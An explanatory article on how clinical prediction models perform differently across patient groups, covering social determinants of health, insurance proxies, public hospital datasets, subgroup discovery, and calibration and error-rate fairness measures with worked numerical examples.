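# How clinical prediction models behave differently across patient groups, and how social determinants of health show up in their learned representations

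## Background: prediction models, social determinants of health and learned representations

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some outcome. Hospitals use these models to help decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. The same model can behave differently across patient groups, and some of these differences correlate with the circumstances in which people live and get care, even when the model receives no information about those circumstances.

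A hospital might use a model to score chest X-rays for pneumonia. A privately insured woman has her X-ray standing up, at a scheduled outpatient appointment. A man on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, has his in an emergency department, lying under a portable machine. The model scores each X-ray from the image alone, and the hospital uses the same cut-off for both patients. Radiologists look first at the images that reach it. If the model tends to score images like his too high, healthy patients like him get unnecessary follow-up tests. If it scores them too low, patients like him with pneumonia wait longer.

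Differences of this kind are common. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single cut-off for everyone. In all 117, the false-alarm rate differed between insurance groups by more than chance would explain. Such a difference is much harder to interpret, because the man and the woman differ not only in insurance but also in how ill they are likely to be, in the machine that took the picture and perhaps in age.

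### What a prediction model takes in and gives out

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether the patient will develop one. Its main example is UTICalc, a diagnostic model small enough to follow by hand, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children between 2 and 23 months old. Children that young cannot give a urine sample on demand, so testing them promptly requires a catheter. Because this is unpleasant, doctors want to know which children need one.

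The 2018 version takes five yes-or-no facts: whether the child is under twelve months, is a girl or an uncircumcised boy, is Black, has a fever above 39°C, and has no other apparent source of fever. (The developers dropped race in 2022 and added two facts about the child's history.) The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact $x_i$ by a weight $b_i$ estimated from past patients, adds the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

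$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_5x_5)}}$$

UTICalc recommends the catheter if $p$ is 2% or more. This is the decision threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient. At this threshold, the model flags about 95% of children who have an infection and about 65% of those who do not. Roughly 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have such an infection. Out of 1,000 of these children, the tool would find about 67 of the 70 infections and recommend some 600 catheters for children without one. Its designers accepted this many false positives because they wanted a screening test that misses very few infections. For antibiotics, which doctors consider once the urine results are in, the threshold is 5%. Choosing a threshold requires judging whether it is worse to miss an infection or to flag a child without one, so two reasonable hospitals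 could set it differently.

### Measuring performance on 100 invented patients

Suppose a pneumonia model gives 100 patients one of four scores, and doctors later establish who had pneumonia.

| Predicted probability | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
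| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

With the decision threshold at 30%, the model flags the 30 patients in the two highest-scoring rows.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it is 14 of 20, or 70%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags: 16 of 80, or 20%. (Many medical papers give its complement, specificity, which here is 80%.)
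- **AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. The 20 and the 80 make 1,600 pairs. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in 1,160 of them and the same score in 280, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,300 / 1,600, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
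- **Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The model is well calibrated in three rows. In the 30% row it is too optimistic, since 40% of those patients had pneumonia.

Lowering the threshold to 20% would raise sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 40%. The AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The same arithmetic shows how one threshold can produce different error rates in two groups. A second group of 100 patients could have the same illnesses in the same rows, but with the model scoring each of them ten points higher, perhaps because of the machine that took their pictures. The AUROC would still be 0.81. But patients who would have scored 20% now score 30%, so they are flagged at the unchanged threshold of 30%. Sensitivity in this group is 90% and the false positive rate is 40%, compared with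 70% and 20% in the first group, a difference that the AUROC alone would not reveal.

### From a scan to a representation

People chose UTICalc's inputs, and a parent could check each of them. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these models, instead consists of about 50,000 brightness values, none of which means anything alone. A neural network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures. Near the end, the network has reduced the image to a fairly short list of numbers, called the learned representation or embedding, and it makes its prediction from that list.

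If $x$ is the image and $f$ is the encoder (the part of the network that produces the representation), the whole model is

$$z = f(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

The second half uses UTICalc's formula, with the numbers in $z$ replacing the five facts about the child. In the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, $z$ has between 384 and 1,024 entries. They kept nine ready-made encoders "frozen" (without further training) and fitted only the weights $w$ and $b$, separately for each of 13 findings such as pneumonia or a fracture. Other developers train the encoder and the final weights together.

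A model that processes health records converts each diagnosis code, laboratory value, prescription or word of a clinical note into numbers, then combines these numbers into one representation of the patient's history.

Nobody decides what each entry of $z$ stands for. Training keeps whatever information helps with the training task, which need not be diagnosis. Several of the nine encoders, for example, learned from general, non-medical image collections. An embedding of a chest X-ray can therefore encode the patient's build, age and posture as well as any disease. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) looks for this kind of information in the early, middle and late layers of models that detect severe thickening of the heart muscle and never received demographic data as input. Other researchers have trained networks to predict a patient's insurance type from a chest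 X-ray.

A result like that does not establish that the model discriminates, and the formula shows why. The representation $z$ may contain information about insurance in a combination of entries that has no weight in $w$, in which case the information does not affect the prediction. If it does affect the prediction, the effect on patients still depends on the threshold and on what doctors do when a patient is flagged. We therefore need separate evidence that a representation contains social information, that the model uses it, and that patients are harmed.

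### Social determinants of health

Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people live, work and get care that affect their health. Healthy People 2030, a US government programme that sets national health objectives, sorts them into five domains:

1. economic stability, such as income and employment;
2. education access and quality, which includes language and literacy;
3. health care access and quality, such as insurance or a clinic within reach;
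4. neighbourhood and built environment, from housing and transport to polluted air;
5. social and community context, for instance family support or discrimination.

How much these conditions matter relative to medicine is contested. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, cite the County Health Rankings, an annual comparison of US counties that attributes 20% of the variation in length and quality of life to clinical care, 40% to social and economic factors, and the rest to behaviour and the physical environment. Such figures are based on many strong correlations, but Yang and colleagues also note active disagreement about how far these correlations reflect cause and effect, so the percentages are best read as rough.

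Hospitals record little about social determinants of health, which makes it harder to evaluate how models handle them. The structured fields of US health records typically hold a patient's insurance type, preferred language, and smoking and alcohol use. Income and education are usually missing. Researchers can use a patient's postcode to add neighbourhood statistics, but these describe the area and may not match the patient's own circumstances. Much of the research therefore relies on insurance type.

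### Insurance as a stand-in for income

The United States has no single health insurer. Most people have private insurance, usually through an employer. According to HHS, the federal health department, Medicare is federal insurance for people aged 65 or older and younger people with certain disabilities or conditions, and its rules are the same across the country. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run jointly, covers people with limited income and resources. Each state has its own Medicaid rules, so a person who qualifies in one state may not qualify in another.

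According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2025), 66.1% of the population had private insurance for at least part of 2024, 19.1% had Medicare and 17.6% had Medicaid. Some people had more than one kind. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) estimates that 8.8% of the population and 12.6% of adults under 65 were uninsured between February and June 2026.

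Insurance type serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for income because the two are correlated. Among adults aged 19 to 64, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 50.7% of those living in poverty had public coverage, compared with 5.7% of those with incomes at least four times the poverty line. The correlation is strong, but about half of the adults in poverty had no public coverage. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), a review of 17 studies, therefore treats Medicaid enrolment as a proxy for economic disadvantage and not as a measure of household income.

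Medicare causes a different problem because it mostly selects for age. In the X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, patients aged 60 or older contributed 81% of the Medicare images, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. A model that does worse on Medicare patients may therefore be doing worse on older people in general. Comparing Medicaid with private insurance avoids most but not all of this problem.

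### How social circumstances leave traces in medical data

Social circumstances affect medical data largely through the care that people receive. A record contains a test result only if somebody ordered the test, and tests are ordered more often for some patients than for others. Yang and colleagues describe primary care research which found that patients with more social risk factors were less likely to receive a mammogram or a vaccination. A model can also learn from a missing result, which might mean that the patient was too healthy to need the test or never got an appointment.

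How often a patient is seen matters in the same way. One study of children with asthma, which Razzano reviews, found missing records for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones. A thin record gives a model less information and can look like the record of a healthy child.

In medical images, traces of social determinants may come from the equipment. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from back to front, with the patient standing at a fixed machine. When a patient is too ill to stand, they bring a portable machine to the bed and take the X-ray from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A neural network can detect this difference from the pixels. If patients with one type of insurance arrive more often through the emergency department, where portable X-rays are more common, the type of X-ray gives some information about insurance even if the patients don't differ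 biologically.

Doctors and nurses often write in their notes that a patient is homeless, unemployed or without family support, but they rarely enter the matching billing code. *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026) cites coding rates as low as 2%, even in populations with documented social needs. A model that reads free text may therefore receive far more social information than one that reads codes from the same hospital, and an evaluator who uses the codes to find homeless patients will miss most of them.

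Even the outcome that a model learns to predict can reflect social conditions. For example, the cost-prediction algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues used spending on care as a proxy for illness.

### The four datasets behind much of the evidence

Much of the published evidence comes from four collections of US hospital data, which researchers can obtain without working at the hospitals concerned.

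**MIMIC-IV** (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) contains the records of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. It includes patients' insurance type for hospital admissions.

**MIMIC-CXR** contains 377,110 chest X-ray images from the same hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*) selected patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then added all their other chest X-rays from those years. Researchers get patients' insurance type by linking the images to MIMIC-IV.

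**eICU** covers 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. It leaves out the hospitals' names but includes their region, size and teaching status (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). The Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC did not take part in the programme that supplied eICU's data, so eICU is useful for checking a model built on MIMIC.

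**CheXpert** (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) consists of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital in California. The X-rays were taken at inpatient and outpatient centres between 2002 and 2017.

Three of the four each describe a single hospital, and two of those three describe the same one. The Boston patients are also not typical of the country. Yang and colleagues compared MIMIC-IV with All of Us, a research dataset with patients from more than 35 US hospitals, and found that the MIMIC-IV patients lived, on average, in richer and better-educated areas.

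## Choosing the patient groups and care settings to compare

Evaluators have to choose which groups to compare before they measure anything, and they will miss differences between groups that nobody defined. Researchers mostly choose race. Of the 20 empirical studies of equity in healthcare AI reviewed in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* (Wang, Emami and colleagues, 2025), 16 examined race or ethnicity and 8 examined socioeconomic status. Manufacturers report much less. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that under 4% of AI medical devices approved in the US include any information on race or ethnicity, and under 1% include socioeconomic information.

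### Race and ethnicity

Race is a social category, and *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. The US government, for example, recently added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category. The paper also warns against treating race as a stand-in for genetic ancestry.

Ideally, patients choose their own category. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* describes the process at one hospital in New York State, where a registration clerk has to remember to ask, feel comfortable asking, and then type in the answer. At some hospitals, clerks have judged by looking at the patient. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) compared the records of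 4,333 children with their parents' reports. The recorded race matched exactly for 41% to 78% of the children, depending on the health system.

These errors affect some groups more than others. Among non-Hispanic patients in the children's emergency department described in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, the records were wrong for 8 of 104 white children, 4 of 54 Black children, and all 15 multiracial children.

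Errors in recorded race can hide a real difference between groups. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records listed as Black 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black, and 1.2% of the other patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients without pneumonia include 200 Black patients, and that a model's false positive rate is 30% for them and 20% for everyone else. The records would put 142 of the Black patients and 10 others in the "Black" group, and leave 58 Black patients in the comparison group. An evaluator would then measure false positive rates of about 29.3% and 20.7%, a gap of about 8.7 points instead of 10. This assumes that the recording errors are unrelated to the model's false positives. If they are related, the measured gap could be smaller or larger than this.

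Broad racial categories also hide differences in model performance. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, where some patients had picked a specific category such as "Asian - Chinese". They divided four broad groups into 26 narrower ones and tested models that predict hospital admission, a critical outcome (death in hospital or a rapid transfer to intensive care) and a return visit within three days. In all 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one narrow group had a false positive rate significantly different from that of its broad group. The AUROC differed in only six. Predictions for all three outcomes were worse for Brazilian patients, whom the database counts as white, than for white patients overall, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the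 share of flagged patients who have the outcome. That measure also depends on how common the outcome is, so part of the difference may reflect different illness rates.

Patients' race is often not recorded. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) report that race is missing for 44.5% of patients in MIMIC-IV and 61.7% at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Were and colleagues note that the missing share can vary widely between racial groups. Dropping these patients may therefore leave an unrepresentative cohort, and it is safer to report them as a separate group.

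### Insurance, neighbourhood and language

Insurance type is easier to get because hospitals need it for billing. It serves as a proxy for income, but Medicare coverage mainly reflects age and disability, so it makes sense to split Medicare patients at age 65.

Measures of area deprivation describe the neighbourhood a patient lives in. The Townsend index, which is common in British research, combines the rates of unemployment, overcrowding, not owning a car and not owning a home. US researchers often use separate neighbourhood statistics instead of a combined index. Yang and colleagues divided intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV into quarters by such statistics and tested a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. The false positive rate was higher for patients from areas with lower incomes, more commuters on public transport and more adults who had not finished high school. An audit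 by race, sex and age would not have shown this directly.

Language affects what gets into the record. A patient who describes chest pain through a relative may give a vaguer history, and a model that uses the doctor's notes depends on that history. Records may contain a preferred language, a note that the patient needs an interpreter, or both. The need for an interpreter indicates a language barrier more directly, since many people who prefer Spanish also speak fluent English.

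### Use of care and care setting

Patients who see doctors often have more data in their records, so the FoMoH benchmark, by Jeanselme and colleagues, compares patients by how much care they use, as well as by sex and race. It tests six health record foundation models, which are encoders trained on large collections of unlabelled records. The researchers froze each encoder, fitted a logistic regression to its representations for each of 14 prediction tasks, and compared the results with those of conventional models.

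To measure use of care, they counted the days per year on which a patient had any recorded visit, diagnosis, procedure, observation or laboratory test, then sorted patients into thirds. The reported gap is the largest difference in AUROC between one group and all other patients. These are the gaps at Columbia for predicting a heart attack within a year among patients at risk:

| Patients divided by | Best conventional model | MOTOR (a foundation model) |
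|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Race | 0.134 | 0.059 |
| Use of care | 0.261 | 0.081 |

An evaluator who compared patients only by sex would have preferred the conventional model and missed its largest weakness, which is that it handles differences in the amount of care poorly. This may be because it works from summaries of recorded events, such as counts, minimums and maximums. Use of care is hard to interpret, however, because the lowest third includes both healthy people who rarely need a doctor and ill people who cannot get an appointment. Dividing this third by insurance may help to tell them apart. The benchmark does not compare patients by use of care in MIMIC-IV, where the measure was not available.

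Care setting means the place where the patient is when the model makes its prediction, such as an outpatient clinic, emergency department, ward or intensive care unit. It indicates how urgent the case is and what equipment and staff are available. But the decisions that send patients to a setting can differ between groups. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses MIMIC data to estimate the risk of death above which patients were admitted to intensive care. The estimates are 6.4% for Asian patients, 4.7% for white patients, 3.9% for Black patients and 3.7% for Hispanic patients. In intensive care, 14.6% of the Asian patients died, compared with 9.7% of the Black patients. A comparison restricted to intensive care would therefore involve groups admitted at different levels of risk. It is useful to evaluate a model in the setting where the hospital will use it, and also to check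 which patients reach that setting.

### Intersections and small groups

An intersection is a group defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women on Medicaid. Comparing patients by one attribute at a time can hide problems in these groups. In *Representational ethical model calibration*, Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that performs better for young women than for men, but worse for elderly women. These differences can cancel out, so a comparison of all women with all men shows no difference.

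The difficulty is that groups shrink quickly. Suppose a hospital has test data on 5,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and divides them by sex, ethnicity, insurance and care setting. With two sexes, five ethnic groups, four kinds of insurance and four settings, there are 160 cells, with an average of 31 patients each. The cells are also uneven. With invented but plausible shares, one path through them looks like this:

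| Group | Patients | With the disease | Drop in sensitivity if the model misses one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 500 | 0.2 points |
| Women (50%) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.4 points |
| Black women (12% of these) | 300 | 30 | 3 points |
| Black women on Medicaid (30% of these) | 90 | 9 | 11 points |
| The same, in intensive care (10% of these) | 9 | 1 | 100 points |

Much larger datasets have the same problem. The 201,000 patients in Movva and colleagues' study included only 250 who identified as Cuban. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), patients had given 8 different answers about race and 48 about ethnicity, but the sample was too small to cross the two, so the researchers merged the answers into five categories. Merging makes the figures steadier but hides the kind of difference that Movva and colleagues found. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few intersections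 in advance, for stated reasons, and to report how many patients with and without the disease each contains. The report should still list intersections that are too small to evaluate, because readers can easily mistake an omitted group for one without problems.

### Groups found from the data

Instead of naming groups in advance, an evaluator can search for patients whom the model serves badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task. If $\ell$ is the model's error on a patient, the search looks for a group $S$ in which

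$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon$$

so that the average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. The members should also be alike enough for somebody to make sense of the group. The search needs patients who were not in the training data, because a neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly and make few errors there.

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) introduces AFISP, a tool that searches for patient groups on which a model performs poorly. The team tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, such as other illnesses, age and where the patient was admitted from. AFISP first finds the 10% of patients for whom the features predict the worst performance. It then learns short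 rules that describe these patients, and keeps the rules that define groups with a clearly low AUROC. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986, but AFISP found 13 groups in which it was below 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model. The lowest was 0.81, among 562 patients with anaemia and an unspecified lung disease. Another of the groups, 3,035 patients transferred from nursing facilities, had an AUROC of 0.93.

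SliceFinder, an older tool, checks every combination of up to two features. On the same data it returned 748 groups, many of which overlapped heavily. In a simulation with one planted group on which the model performed poorly, SliceFinder found the group 95% of the time, compared with 83% for AFISP, but SliceFinder becomes very slow with thousands of features. Both tools can only define groups using the features the evaluator provides, and the 91 features here did not include race or insurance.

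Representational Ethical Model Calibration, the method of Carruthers and colleagues, groups patients by a learned description of them instead of searching for short rules. ("Calibration" here means checking a model's error across groups, not the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies.) They trained a neural network on 150,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study, to predict HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They then tested it on another 50,000 participants and scaled the error for how much HbA1c varies in each group. The scaled error was 0.187 for men and 0.151 for women. It was 0.185 for people with above-average Townsend deprivation and 0.158 for the rest.

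They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each participant's data to two numbers. These numbers place each participant on a map, with similar people close together. They used a statistical clustering method to divide the map into 50 groups and measured the prediction error in each. The error varied more between these groups than between men and women or between more and less deprived people. Among the groups with high prediction error, four of the five largest differed significantly from the other participants in average deprivation.

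The 50 groups are somewhat arbitrary. Carruthers and colleagues chose the number themselves and found that the groups were not well separated. They caution that the method may not find consistent groups, because training an autoencoder involves randomness. They also excluded everyone with missing values, and dropped income as a variable because too many participants had no income data.

Bissoto and colleagues compared groups found by clustering with named groups, such as Black patients or patients over 60, using 22,281 chest X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert and a model that detects an enlarged heart. They clustered the images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and features from a general-purpose image model. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups and from 39% to 60% across the named groups. This comparison overstates the advantage of clustering, because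 clustering on the model's predictions partly sorts patients by the model's own output. For example, the group with 98% sensitivity consists largely of images that the model scores high, so the model flags nearly all of them, including 98% of those without an enlarged heart.

Other groups in that study are more informative but harder to act on. One consists largely of patients who have tubes or other support devices and need an interpreter. The model's sensitivity is 37% for this group, compared with 47% overall, and either the devices or something related to language might explain the difference. The available data did not explain one group and only partly explained six others.

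Even so, a search can find groups that differ in their social circumstances. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) splits 3,550 people into a half that a classifier ranks well and a half that it ranks badly. The badly ranked half had an average income of 2.2 times the poverty line, compared with 3.3 times in the other half, and was 27.2% Black, compared with 13.5%.

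With a named group, such as Medicaid patients, a hospital knows whether its next patient belongs, can compare its results for that group with another hospital's, and can explain them to patients. A cluster found at one hospital may not exist at another, and a group selected for its bad results will tend to look worse than it is. Named groups are therefore better suited to the main comparison, and searches to suggesting further groups to test on new patients.

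### When social data are missing

If records don't include patients' income or education, an evaluator can link their addresses to neighbourhood statistics, extract this information from clinical notes, or ask the patients. The data are useful for evaluation even if the model never receives them.

Yang and colleagues used postcodes to link MIMIC-IV patients to statistics for their county. Some postcodes straddle counties, so they used the share of homes in each county as the probability that the patient lived there. They had statistics for smaller areas but didn't use them, because they could help to identify patients. Grouping patients by county is very coarse. The linked data cover only Massachusetts, which has 14 counties, so "patients from low-income areas" are in effect all the patients from a few counties, whether they are rich or poor themselves. Addresses can also be out of date,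 and a homeless patient may not have one.

Clinical notes describe individual patients, so they can be used to sort patients into groups. Wang and colleagues mention an algorithm that identified transgender patients from keywords and billing codes, and similar methods can look for homelessness or unemployment. A simple keyword search will also pick up "denies being homeless", "was homeless in 2015" and "lives with unemployed son". Better language models make fewer of these mistakes, but they cannot find information that was never recorded. If staff ask about housing only when a patient looks poor, patients whose housing problems go unnoticed will end up in the comparison group.

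Surveying everyone would avoid this problem, but few people respond. Yang and colleagues report that under 15% of participants in All of Us had completed its survey on social determinants, and that each had answered only once, so the answers may be out of date. An evaluator can still use even a small survey to check how often the linked or extracted data are right in each group.

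## Measuring how the model behaves in each group

After choosing the groups, an evaluator computes the same measures in each one and compares the results. A model can do better in one group than in another on some measures and worse on others. For example, it may detect more of one group's illnesses but also raise more false alarms in that group and underestimate its risk. Which measure matters most depends on how the hospital uses the score.

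### Weaker ranking and shifted scores

A model can rank patients less accurately in one group than in another, so that the scores of ill and healthy patients overlap more in that group. Or it can rank patients equally well within both groups but give everyone in one group higher or lower scores.

Take three invented groups. In group A, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for patients without the disease and 1.5 for patients with it. In group B both means are 0.4 higher. In group C healthy patients score as they do in group A, but ill patients average only 0.9. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the two means, $t$ is the decision threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

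$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Phi(\mu_1 - t), \qquad \text{FPR} = \Phi(\mu_0 - t)$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. The hospital uses one threshold for everybody, 0.66, which gives 80% sensitivity in group A.

| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, ill | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
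| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 80% | 26% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.86 | 89% | 40% |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 60% | 26% |

As in the earlier pneumonia example, shifting a group's scores upwards leaves its AUROC unchanged but raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern between racial groups in their chest X-ray models.

Raising the threshold by 0.4 for group B alone would give it exactly group A's error rates, although using different thresholds for different groups creates other problems. No threshold does this for group C, which needs a better model or better data. Lowering group C's threshold to 0.06 would bring sensitivity back to 80% but raise the false positive rate to 48%.

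If a published table shows that sensitivity and the false positive rate are both higher in one group, or both lower, the model's scores for that group have probably shifted. If sensitivity is lower in one group but the false positive rate is not, the model is worse at ranking that group's ill patients above its healthy ones.

### Error rates and calibration by group

Equalized odds is the requirement that sensitivity and the false positive rate both match across groups. The equalized-odds difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is the larger of the two gaps:

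$$\text{EOD}(a,b) = \max\bigl(|\text{sensitivity}_a - \text{sensitivity}_b|,\; |\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b|\bigr)$$

For A and B, it is 14 percentage points, the difference between their false positive rates. The single number doesn't show which group is worse off or for which kind of error, so an evaluator should report the underlying rates next to it.

Calibration needs a different calculation. To get the expected calibration error of group $g$, the evaluator sorts its patients into $M$ bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction $\bar p$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar y$:

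$$\text{ECE}_g = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_{m,g}}{n_g}\,\bigl|\bar y_{m,g} - \bar p_{m,g}\bigr|$$

Here $n_{m,g}$ is the number of the group's patients in bin $m$, and $n_g$ is the size of the group. In the earlier example of 100 pneumonia patients, only the 30% row was wrong. It held a fifth of the patients and was off by 10 points, so the error is 0.02. In the second group, whose scores were all 10 points higher, the error is 0.08.

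An average like this can be small even when predictions in one bin are badly wrong. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a procedure for auditing clinical models, therefore also reports the largest gap in any bin. In tests on synthetic patients, this gap averaged 0.34, about five times the expected calibration error, and the patient attributes with the worst calibration often differed between the two measures.

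Small groups also tend to look worse calibrated than they are. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn that the usual estimates of calibration error depend on sample size, and propose a measure that is less affected. Chance pushes the observed frequency up in some bins and down in others, and these deviations don't cancel because the estimates use their absolute values. For patients with a true risk of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to be off by about 7 percentage points on average in a bin of 20 patients, but by only 0.7 points in a bin of 2,000.

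The calibration slope and intercept show the direction of the error, which the expected calibration error does not. For each group the evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome $Y$ on the log-odds of the predicted probability $\hat p$:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha_g + \beta_g \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The slope is $\beta_g$. The intercept is the value of $\alpha_g$ fitted with $\beta_g$ fixed at 1, as in *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with low predictions too low and high ones too high, as *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains.

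Suppose that 20% of the patients in both A and B have the disease, and that the developers converted scores into probabilities using group A's data. Group A then has an intercept of 0. Group B has an intercept of −0.6, and its patients with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of only 19%. Group B's slope is exactly 1, so an evaluator who reported only the slope, as many do, would miss the error. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the calibration slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. They argue that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration.

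Calibration and ranking are independent, so neither can replace the other. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme models. One gives every patient the group's average risk, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell patients apart. The other ranks patients perfectly by giving every healthy patient a risk slightly under 50% and every ill patient a risk slightly over 50%, but these probabilities are badly wrong.

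### Why the measures conflict when disease rates differ

Doctors who see an alert may care most about its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It seems reasonable to want this to be equal across groups, along with sensitivity and the false positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is impossible in general. If $p$ is the prevalence, or the share of the group that has the condition, then

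$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.5 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In the group with a prevalence of 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 ill patients. Because the PPV is 0.5, it also flags 160 of the 800 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the group with a prevalence of 40%, it flags 320 of the 400 ill patients and therefore 320 of the 600 healthy ones, a false positive rate of 0.53. If the false positive rate were instead 0.20 in both groups, the PPV would rise to 0.73 in the group with the higher prevalence. At the same sensitivity, the groups can have equal PPVs and equal false positive rates only if their prevalences are equal or the model produces no false positives.

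Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values meant the error rates had to differ.

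Disease rates also differ between social groups, partly because of social determinants of health. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to show that when disease rates differ, even a model that predicts as well as the data allow will generally have unequal error rates across groups.

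Suppose that 31% of group B has the disease, while the figure for group A is still 20%. The model is now perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a score at the threshold means an 18% risk in either one. Group B has more high-risk patients, so sensitivity is still 80% in A and 89% in B, and the false positive rates are still 26% and 40%. If only 20% of group B has the disease, these error rates don't change, but a score at the threshold means an 11% risk in B, and the model overestimates risk there. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the error rates alone whether a group's scores are too high.

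Pfohl and colleagues also describe the reverse situation, in which a disease looks the same in every group but is more common in one. A model that is not given patients' groups has equal error rates across groups but is poorly calibrated. If a group D had group A's score distributions but a prevalence of 40%, the model would still flag 80% of its ill patients and 26% of its healthy ones. But group D patients at the threshold would have a 37% risk, about twice what the model predicts.

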